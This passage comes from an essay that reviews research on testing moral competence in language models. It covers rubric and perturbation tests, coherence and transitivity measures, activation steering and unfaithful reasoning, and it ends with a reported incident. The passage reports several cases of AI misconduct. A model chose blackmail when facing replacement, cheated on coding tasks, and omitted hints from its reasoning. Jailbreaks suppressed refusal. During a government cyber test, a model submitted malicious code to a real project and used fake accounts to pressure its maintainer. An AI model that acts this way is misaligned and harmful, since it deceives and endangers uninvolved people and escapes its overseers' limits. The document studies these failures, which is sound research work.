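| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The three leading models captured 84 to 89% of the human criteria, far more than their ordinary answers had satisfied. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that the models can identify morally relevant facts and see why they matter. The result at least makes it hard to argue that the models could not produce the considerations missing from their answers.

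But a high capture rate is only weak evidence of moral ability. The small, old models in the bottom four rows captured 81 to 86%, and Mistral 7B, from 2023, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the ordinary answers, by contrast, every leading model beat every small one by about 10 points or more.

Zhu and Lazar accept that even small models have most of the moral knowledge, and suggest that later training determines how well a model organises it. They may be right, since listing considerations takes less skill than weighing them. But lists may also be too easy to match, because criteria such as "considers everyone affected" and "admits uncertainty" belong in a rubric for almost any dilemma. Researchers could test this by giving the marker a rubric that a model had written for a different dilemma. If a list about chess tutors captured 60% of the criteria for the awful dinner, capturing 86% with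 the right list would be much less impressive.

How the system is used also matters, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice gets the answer without the rubric. If a model would list the brother's insulin when asked for relevant considerations but omits it when the woman asks what to do, the model has the knowledge but she still overlooks the insulin. The ordinary answers are better evidence for the verdict claim.

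Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar also found 5,748 criteria that only the models included and 2,542 that only the philosophers included, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They chose the dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most to add, so the overall ratio may be higher.

However, well over half of the models' extra criteria concerned either practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting both sides fairly, or humility about what one knows. Excluding those two categories for both the models and the philosophers lowers the ratio to about 1.4 to 1. The philosophers more often added case-specific points, such as the effect on someone's career or on an institution, while the models more often added points about deception, dignity and shame, which are plainly moral. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the other additions may not count as moral considerations.

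Zhu and Lazar also compared the wording of criteria in which a philosopher and a model made nearly the same point. Answers satisfied the philosopher's version 81% of the time and the model's 89%. The philosophers tended to put several demands into one criterion, such as a solution that was both suitable and humane, although MoReBench's instructions had told them to keep each criterion to a single point and to include only what most good answers would contain. Zhu and Lazar therefore had GPT-5.4 rewrite any criterion that was too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

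Both of those models were among the 13 whose scores went up, but the others gained about as much, so there is no sign of bias towards their own answers. The more serious worry is that any test gets easier when its questions become more general. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to consider that the brother will be waiting in the cold without his medicine. If the rewritten version requires only a mention of the brother, a careless answer will satisfy it. A philosopher like McDowell would say that moral perception consists largely in noticing such particulars, and the rewriting may have removed some of the chances for a good answer to show it.

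The models' scores are also closer together on the rewritten test, spanning 7.6 points instead of 11.7. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have already replaced the leading ones Zhu and Lazar tested, and even a large improvement in moral reasoning could add only about ten points on these criteria.

Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could write good rubrics and still fail in messier situations, where it has to work out for itself what matters, and that rubrics don't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it. They also say that without giving people the same task, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person would get. The experts' answers to 30 of the dilemmas are a start. The poor answers that Chiu and colleagues commissioned would be just as useful, because anyone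 could mark them again with the rewritten criteria. If they still scored well below the good ones, the models' higher marks would be some evidence of good reasoning. If they also rose to nearly 90%, the rewriting would have made the test too easy to show who reasons well.

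## Testing whether verdicts follow the morally relevant facts

A marker with a rubric can check whether an answer mentions the insulin in the woman's bag, but not whether the insulin affected the advice. To test that, the marker has to remove the insulin from the story and ask the question again.

Haas and colleagues, including Joshua May, recommended tests of this kind in their 2026 *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. According to UAB Reporter, they think proof of competence is also likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. A hospital that uses a model to help allocate organs can't check every case beforehand, so it needs some reason to expect good verdicts in unchecked cases.

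### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle the *facsimile problem*, meaning that a system may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning stated in it. The roadmap therefore calls for tests designed to expose imitators. In terms of Bayes's theorem, such tests lower the probability that an imitator passes.

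One way to test this is to ask about situations that were not in a model's training data. UAB Reporter mentions an example from the roadmap that involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Something close to this would happen if a man donated sperm so that his father and his father's new wife could have a baby. He would be the baby's biological father and, because his own father was raising it, also its half-brother. A system that matched surface patterns might condemn this as incest because the story shares so many words with descriptions of incest. But no relatives have had sex, and the real worries are things like what the child will learn about its origins and whether the donor felt free to refuse.

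Testers can expose a model that only imitates moral judgement by changing the details of a familiar question. Haas and colleagues call the way ethics depends on context *moral multidimensionality*. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose writing questions with many replaceable details, some relevant and some not, to see whether a model can tell them apart. They also want testers to vary the wording and format, because small changes in these can alter a model's answers. In one case they cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

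*Moral pluralism*, the variation in morality between cultures and areas of life, is harder to deal with. Haas and colleagues suggest that it may take a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures, and do not think a clever test can solve it. Pluralism also complicates the other tests, because a change that looks irrelevant may matter morally. For example, moving a dinner party to another country may change whether a guest who leaves food on his plate is being rude.

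### Building a test

A *perturbation test* changes one feature of a case and checks whether the verdict changes as it should. The woman's dilemma could supply several such tests. In the original case, she should stay with the injured man, and her brother will only have to wait if she does.

| Change to the story | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|
| The man's coat is blue instead of green | Stay the same |
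| A neighbour tells the story instead of the woman | Stay the same |
| A paramedic is already treating the man | Change |
| The man is sunbathing | Change |
| The same facts are scattered through three pages about her afternoon | Stay the same |

The tester can then ask the model to justify its verdict and challenge the justification.

Testers need to make both morally relevant and irrelevant changes to a case. A card with "help him" printed on it always gives the same verdict, so it passes every test that makes an irrelevant change and fails every test that makes a relevant one. A system that reversed its verdict whenever anything changed would pass the tests with relevant changes and fail the others. The tester still needs her own moral judgement to decide which changes are relevant, but she can choose ones that hardly anyone would dispute.

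### Changing what should not matter

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used posts from early 2025 to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. A language model rewrote each post in eleven ways, and four other models judged who was at fault.

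Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is similar to the variation without any edits, since the models gave different verdicts on 4% to 13% of posts when given the same text again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. The model that rewrote these posts told the story either in the first person or as an account of "the main person", and it also removed the forum's slang.

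This larger figure is harder to interpret. Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. But a sensible reader may trust a neutral account more than one from somebody defending himself, and so reach a different verdict without making a mistake. Some of the short additions that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used to push models towards blaming or excusing the narrator could also reasonably change a verdict. For example, a narrator who admits that this isn't the first time he has reacted this way gives some evidence about his character.

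The format of the question affected the models' verdicts more than the story did. When models received the same post but gave their explanation before the verdict, or received the instructions in a different place, their verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Across three formats, including one that supplied the post with no instructions, they agreed 35.7% of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from the scoring, because a model had to sort free-form advice into five categories, and two people who did the same sorting agreed on only 66% of a sample. This scoring problem does not affect the 67.6% figure.

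Most of the instability was in morally ambiguous posts, where a small change can reasonably alter the verdict. The Reddit results are therefore better evidence that models judge close cases unreliably than that they can't recognise an obvious wrong. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, likewise describe models as brittle when values conflict, and test them on dilemmas about driverless cars with failed brakes.

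In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) also included obvious cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Before each case, the model read an unrelated short story or saw an unrelated picture. The 60 distractors were divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. For instance, a model might read about a foul smell and then about what happened "later".

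After an unpleasant story, Llama 3.2 3B became on average over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral action in obvious cases. But neutral and pleasant stories also made it less likely to do so. For all the models, unpleasant stories reduced the likelihood of a moral choice by at most about ten points more than neutral stories did, so most of Llama's drop came from adding a story of any kind. Llama was one of three small models in the study, each with three or four billion parameters. The fourth model, GPT-4.1, showed no significant effect in most comparisons.

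Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to that context. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that the user's experience with a dirty roommate might have left him in a bad mood, which could affect his decision. It predicted what a person in that mood would do instead of answering what to do. This suggests that the failure may occur because a system trained to continue human stories continues the story instead of judging it.

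### Hiding what does matter

Models also need to find the relevant facts without help. Kilov and colleagues point out that published dilemmas leave out irrelevant details, use verbs such as "steal" and "lie" that already imply a judgement, and usually end with a choice between two options. Snoswell and colleagues also object that existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgements.

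In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues gave twelve published cases to six models and to members of the public. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers. Four of the six models did better than the public at identifying what mattered morally, and none did worse at this or at any of the other four skills tested.

For the second experiment, the researchers took twelve cases from an unpublished collection, removed the morally loaded language and surrounded the morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This time, three of the six models did worse than the public at identifying the relevant facts, and the other three did about as well.

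The differences were modest. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score *β* and estimates its chance of beating the public as 1/(1 + e^(−*β*)). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's *β* was 0.14 in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second, so its chance of winning a comparison fell from about 53% to 41%. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers for each case but used each AI model's first answer, which makes the models' poor results weaker evidence against them. This doesn't explain why the models did worse in the second experiment, since the human answers were selected the same way both times.

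The cause could be the irrelevant details, the plainer language or the newness of the cases, because all three changed together. Researchers could test the effect of the irrelevant details by giving models the same new cases with and without them. Professional philosophers also did no better than the public on any of the skills. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help people notice what matters, or perhaps the assessors, who were also members of the public, couldn't recognise a more perceptive answer.

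### Four measures of coherence

Most of these tests depend on someone judging which answer is better. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) try to avoid this by measuring whether a model's choices are coherent, whatever values they express.

They tested nine models on three simulated jobs. In one, an AI system monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, a support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer on a tight budget. In the third, a customer asks an agent at a financial company a question about data, and the agent decides whether to answer directly or, as the company prefers, send a link to the privacy policy.

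Libert and colleagues wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness. The leak ranges from a contained breach to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each model 100 times on each of the 25 combinations and recorded how often it entered the code. They calculated three of their four measures from these rates.

*Stability* (*S*) compares how often the model enters the code under each of the five wordings. *S* is 1 if these rates are equal. It is 0 if, at every level of seriousness, the model always enters the code under two wordings and never under the other three. The calculation allows for the differences that chance would produce in 100 runs.

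*Monotonicity* (*M*) measures how consistently the model responds to rising stakes. As the leak gets worse, the model may become more willing to act, become less willing, or stay the same, but it should not go back and forth. *M* is the net change from the lowest level to the highest, divided by the sum of the sizes of the changes between adjacent levels. Suppose the model enters the code in 20%, 40%, 30%, 50% and 60% of runs at the five levels. The net change is 40 points and the sum is 20 + 10 + 20 + 10 = 60 points, so *M* is about 0.67, before a correction for chance. A model whose rate never changes scores 1.

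*Decisiveness* (*D*) is low if the choice is close to a coin toss. If *p* is the rate at one level of seriousness, *D* is 1 minus four times the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across the levels. A rate of 50% at every level gives 0, a rate of 90% gives 0.64, and a rate of 0% or 100% gives 1.

*Pareto viability* (*P*) is measured on extra versions of each scenario in which everyone affected prefers the same option and everyone in authority permits it. For example, the manager may approve the use of the code. If *c* is the proportion of runs in which the model picks that option, *P* = 2*c* − 1. A model that picks it in 80% of runs scores 0.6, and one that guesses scores 0.

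The overall score is

*C* = (*S* × *M* × *D* × max(0, *P*))^(1/4).

With *S* at 0.8, *M* at 1, *D* at 0.5 and *P* at 0.6, the product is 0.24 and *C* is about 0.70. If *P* drops to 0, *C* is also 0, but an ordinary average of the four would still be about 0.58. Libert and colleagues chose this formula because they consider each property essential. It correctly gives the printed card a score of 0, because a system that always enters the code is perfectly stable, monotonic and decisive but right in only half of the clear cases, which makes both *P* and *C* 0.

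| Model | Chemical leak | Data question | Upgrade | Average *C* | Largest shift from rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
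| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

A shift of 99 points means that a model almost always took an action under one wording and almost never under another, at the same level of seriousness. This is the largest shift in 135 comparisons (nine models, three scenarios and five levels), but eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one comparison. The finding depends on the wordings being morally equivalent. If one wording made the ban on using the code sound firmer, a model would have a legitimate reason to take the action less often under that wording. But this is unlikely to explain such large shifts in so many models.

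The models usually responded sensibly to rising stakes, with *M* below 0.9 in only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. But on the data question, six of the nine models had a decisiveness below 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fully decisive there and disclosed the information nearly every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference in 85% to 90% of runs. Their scores were almost identical, as they should be, because the measure doesn't favour either choice. Claude lost points because it kept disclosing even after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

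Decisiveness is the most questionable of the four measures. Tossing a coin can be reasonable when two options are equally good, as it would have been for Winfield's wavering robot, but Libert and colleagues' measure would give a coin-tossing robot a *D* of 0. The measure makes more sense in the case of the elderly customer, because it is hard to justify pressing an upgrade on one customer but not on another in the same position.

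Libert and colleagues say they want to demonstrate a method, not to rank models, and three scenarios are too few for a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the data question, so a fourth scenario could easily move it up or down the table. The scores also depend on settings such as *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. In a separate test about insider trading, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6.

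### Whether the choices form a ranking

Someone who chooses by weighing moral values should be able to rank them, at least in a given situation. If she thinks cruelty is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, she should think cruelty worse than disrespect. This property is called *transitivity*. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for it in *Do large language models rank moral values?*

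The researchers gave each model pairs of wrongs, each described in one sentence, and had it choose the worse one. Each wrong violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The seven principles form 21 pairs, which the researchers presented at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They could read the probability that a model assigned to each answer before it produced a word, so they did not need to ask each question many times.

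A set passes the weakest standard if the model follows the same ranking in every pair with a probability of at least 50%. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed. The strict standard requires at least 90%, and only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues also tested the looser idea that a model might switch between several rankings from one occasion to the next, but only 13 sets fitted this.

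They fairly describe the structure in the choices as partial and unstable, but there is far more of it than chance would produce. Seven items form 21 pairs, which can be settled in 2^21 ways, or about 2.1 million. Only 5,040 of these correspond to a ranking of the items, so random choices would fit a ranking about once in 416 sets. The test is also strict, because a single out-of-place choice can make a set fail.

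The effect of order is more worrying. Swapping the order of the two wrongs in each pair changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may have been small, since two adjacent wrongs trading places would count as a change. But in one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, as researchers often do. Four of the five models now fitted a single ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom, much as most people rank them. In this invented example with three wrongs, averaging creates a ranking that neither set contains:

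| Judgement | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A is worse than C | 30% | 90% | 60% |

In set 1, the model usually rates A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, which is a cycle. In set 2, the cycle is reversed. The averages rank A worst, then B, then C. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that the model has an orderly set of values.

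Averaging across both orders can still be informative. Suppose a model favours whichever wrong comes first, and picks A over B 80% of the time in one order and 40% in the other. The average of 60% cancels the bias and may reveal a real preference. This helps describe the model, but the bias can still affect the answer a user gets by asking once, in one order. The agreement on physical care and loyalty may also have a simpler explanation. People had rated the physical harms as more serious than the disloyal acts at every level of severity, so the models may have been responding to how bad the examples were rather than to which principle they violated.

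All five models answered without reasoning first, because the method requires the probabilities for the first word. Models sometimes reach different conclusions when they can reason, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the models' choices more transitive. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that explicit deliberation made verdicts only a little more stable, which gives some reason to doubt that reasoning would fix the problem.

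### Challenging the justification

Questioning a model's reasons might also expose it as an imitator. Henselmans and colleagues asked nine models for a verdict on each of 200 hard dilemmas. Another model then identified the type of argument each answer used and asked the standard critical questions for that type. If an answer said that the woman should stay because the man might otherwise die, the questioner might ask how likely that is and whether other consequences matter as much. Two language models scored the replies on whether their claims were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. People settled the cases where these two judges disagreed about whether there was a failure.

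The replies failed at least one criterion in 18.2% of cases, but rates ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most failures came from hedging. Only 2.1% of the defences received the lowest mark for sticking to a position, given when the model contradicted or abandoned its original argument. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't distinguish evasive qualifications from wise ones, so Claude's high rate may partly reflect appropriate caution.

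GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also the two judges. This could have helped GPT-5.4, but the judges disagreed about only 0.5% of its defences. Most of Claude's failures were for not fully answering the questions, and the two judges failed its defences for this at similar rates.

Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis is false for these dilemmas. That form predicts that an imitator's argument will fail once somebody questions its individual steps, and the result does refute this prediction. But language models have trained on an enormous number of arguments, including objections and replies, so a good imitator should be able to defend an argument through several rounds of questions. A successful defence also doesn't show that the stated reason led to the verdict. On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model that the researchers could check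 used one type of argument while reasoning and another when it justified its answer.

The study of coherence used the same nine models, and GPT-5.4, the best at defending its verdicts, had the lowest average score. Rewording alone shifted its choices by up to 97 points. A person who asks such a model for advice may get a verdict that depends on her phrasing, along with a defence she can't fault. With different phrasing, she might have found the opposite verdict just as convincing.

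### What a failure or a pass can show

People fail some of these tests too, so a standard of moral competence that required perfect stability would exclude everyone. The order in which people read moral dilemmas affects their judgements, and Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful.

The requirement has to be a matter of degree. A person who judges a close case differently after lunch may still be competent, but if her view on whether to help a badly injured man depended on the colour of his coat, we would conclude that she wasn't responding to the injury. Researchers could find a fair threshold by giving people the same cases and changes as the models. Wasson and colleagues say it is unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than people. They also cite research which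 found that human moral judgements are transitive, so people may do better than models on tests of transitivity.

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and may do better, so the results don't establish how current models will perform. But a model can do well on ordinary moral questions even when its verdicts depend heavily on wording or order, as these studies show. A developer who claims that a new model is competent should therefore have to repeat the tests on it.

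A system that passed all these tests might still not be competent. If it ranked wrongs alphabetically, for example, its choices would be transitive. Llama 3.3 scored a perfect 1.00 on the chemical leak scenario. Libert and colleagues report that several of the smaller models in that scenario did what the engineer asked, however serious the leak became. That policy is coherent, but a system could follow it without considering the school at all.

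Tests that change the morally relevant facts are harder to pass by such means, because the verdict has to change with those facts. Even so, a delivery robot might respond to something that merely accompanies injury. If it stops whenever a person on the ground is fully dressed, it will stop for the injured man, whatever the colour of his coat, and pass the sunbather. A tester can expose the mistake by having a swimmer collapse on the beach, but only if she thinks of that case. Otherwise she would need evidence from inside the robot about what it had detected.

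## Checking causes inside the system and conduct outside it

Adding cases can help the tester rule out some explanations of the robot's verdicts, but a finite set of verdicts always fits more than one. If the robot can talk, asking for its reasons only gives her more output to explain. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, describe the same difficulty with language models, where a model that has learned to sound morally mature will do well on a test of how mature it sounds, whatever produced its answers.

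An evaluator can learn more by changing something inside the system and checking whether its verdict changes. She can also give the system a job that is harder to finish if it behaves well, and watch what it does.

### Changing a pattern inside a model

A language model turns the text of a case into long lists of numbers called *activations*. To find a pattern that represents harm, researchers can run the model on many stories where somebody gets hurt and on matched stories where nobody does. They average the activations for each group and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages were (4, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be *v* = (3, 0), so the first number would carry the information about harm. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, and the pattern is usually spread across many of them.

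The researchers then alter the activations. Adding *v* to the activations for a harmless story turns (1, 1) into (4, 1), the model's usual activations for a harmful one. Removing the component along *v* turns (4, 1) into (0, 1). The model continues from the altered activations, and the researchers check whether its verdict changes as they predicted.

Suppose an engineer finds a pattern for injury in the network that controls the robot. Strengthening the pattern when the robot meets a sunbather should make the robot stop, and suppressing it when the robot meets the injured man should make the robot roll past him. Neither change should affect what the robot does at a red light, and adding a random pattern of the same size should have very little effect. The engineer also has to include both resting and collapsed swimmers in the matched cases, or she may find the pattern for clothing and think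 it represents injury. This test follows the same logic as removing a component from LIDA, except that nobody built this component or knows in advance where it is.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, on small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They found one internal pattern for whether a request was harmful and another for refusing it. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern could make the models treat harmless requests as harmful. Strengthening the refusal pattern tended to make them refuse without changing their judgement of whether the request was harmful. Some *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, weakened the refusal pattern but left the harmfulness pattern in place, so the models helped with requests that they still represented as harmful.

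Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a larger study in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They identified patterns for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then altered some of them during a fictional exercise in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that it could blackmail the person responsible. An early version of the model chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised this to 72%, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it to zero.

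These effects are large, and they show that an internal state can change what a model does when it faces a moral choice. But desperation is not a moral consideration, and a model swayed by it resembles the people who became less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. The experiment doesn't show that the model felt desperate, or that it ever refrained from blackmail because blackmail wrongs someone.

Schacht and Lanquillon's *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits* (2025) comes closer to moral considerations. According to Kasat and colleagues, it used *ablation* (switching off parts of a network) to identify clusters of artificial neurons specialised for different dimensions of morality. The most useful result for the competence claim would be that switching off a cluster for fairness changes verdicts about a rigged competition but not verdicts about cruelty.

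### What an intervention can miss

Researchers may find a pattern in a model's activations that plays no part in its verdict. A cash register prints the time on the receipt, but setting its clock forward doesn't change the bill. A program trained to read a model's activations might detect with 99% accuracy whether a story involves an injury, even if the model's verdict depends only on who is telling the story. Finding a pattern is therefore only weak evidence that it affects the verdict until researchers change the pattern and check whether the verdict changes.

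Changing a pattern inside the network can also mislead researchers. A large enough change may put the network into a state that no real case would produce. A doctor can make a patient's leg kick by stimulating a nerve, which shows that the nerve can move the leg but not why the patient kicked a ball yesterday. A failed intervention is ambiguous too, because a network may represent harm in several places, and the others may make up for the one that researchers suppressed. The most convincing experiments use small changes and check that the pattern also varies as expected in ordinary cases.

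A moral consideration can cause a verdict but push it in the wrong direction. Vanderelst and Winfield's malicious robot predicted where the player was going and used the prediction against her. Erasing its representation of her interests would have made it less harmful. An engineer therefore has to check that strengthening the pattern that represents harm makes the robot more inclined to help.

### Whether written reasoning is the real reasoning

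The reasoning that a language model writes before it answers may leave out what caused the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues asked models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in only 39%.

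Little harm is done when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint in an exam question. But if the hidden influence had been a patient's accent, an inspector reading the reasoning would usually have missed it. The study of emotion patterns found a similar mismatch. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat more on programming tasks with impossible requirements, yet its reasoning sometimes still read as composed and methodical.

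Written reasoning can still be a cause of the answer, and a tester can check whether it is by editing the reasoning. If a model writes that the woman should hurry to the station because of the insulin, the tester can delete that sentence and let the model continue. If the verdict changes, the sentence was contributing to it. If the verdict stays the same, the sentence may have had no effect, or the model may have worked out the same point again after the deletion.

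### Mature language and the choices that go with it

Kasat and colleagues looked for a mismatch within the answer itself. In their March 2026 study, 13 models responded to six classic dilemmas, including a broken promise and the case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. Each model answered each dilemma in three styles, three times per style.

The researchers classified the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those at the middle stages about social expectations and rules, and those at the highest about abstract principles. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with roughly 20% of people's. Only 10% of the models' answers were at Stage 4, where about half of people's reasoning falls.

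For most models, the reasons and the choice broadly matched. The association between them was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models regularly gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that fitted Stage 3 or 4 better. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch *moral decoupling*. The gaps were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two large models trained to reason at length.

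However, a Stage 4 choice is hard to define because Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice. Heinz might refuse to steal because he fears prison or because he respects everyone's rights. Language models assigned the stages and no human raters checked them, so some of the decoupling may come from how the models matched choices to stages. A clearer test would count the answers whose stated reasons support the opposite choice.

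Kasat and colleagues also found that each model stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, and concluded that models do not adapt their reasoning to the problem. That conclusion goes too far, because a committed Kantian would argue from principle in every dilemma and could still notice that one involves a theft and another a lie.

They suggest that training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without what normally underlies it. They call this *moral ventriloquism*, present it as a hypothesis, and say confirming it would take evidence from inside the models. Their study also isn't evidence about conduct, because the models only said what they would choose.

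### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, could break into simulated computer networks. In the worst run, after permitted methods had failed, Mythos 5 looked for another way in and picked a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

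The test conditions were unusually permissive. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some of the challenges had faulty instructions, which put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI accepted that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. These conditions made it possible for the model to reach a stranger, but they do not explain why it tried to deceive that person.

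One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise, since it had referred to such people as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary to avoid running out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then let the model continue from the edited summary, with simulated responses in place of the internet.

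The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. The clarifications made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked or prepared to attack, and at the highest level it did one or the other in all 25 replays. The researchers also asked the model directly about its situation, starting from the same summaries. With about four clarifications, most of its answers already described an attack as something that would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test.

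This is a perturbation test of conduct, and its result is clearer than those of most tests of verdicts. Few facts are more relevant than whether the victim is real, yet Mythos 5 acted the same way when that fact was changed, even though what it said was different.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 replays, which Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find concerning. But the prohibition stopped most of the attacks, whereas 16 facts that made them wrong had stopped none. Mythos 5 was therefore able to change course, and an order affected its behaviour far more than a stranger's interests did. Alternatively, the new section may have worked by drawing the model's attention to a question it had been overlooking. A replay with an equally prominent section that described the harm but gave no order would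 help to separate these explanations.

Anthropic ran its own replays. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the record, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic has an interest in how people see its product, and AISI has one in how they see its test, but both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models compared.

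### Reasons that all point one way

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly that the maintainer was not. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must be solvable, so this route must be part of it, which assumes the conclusion.

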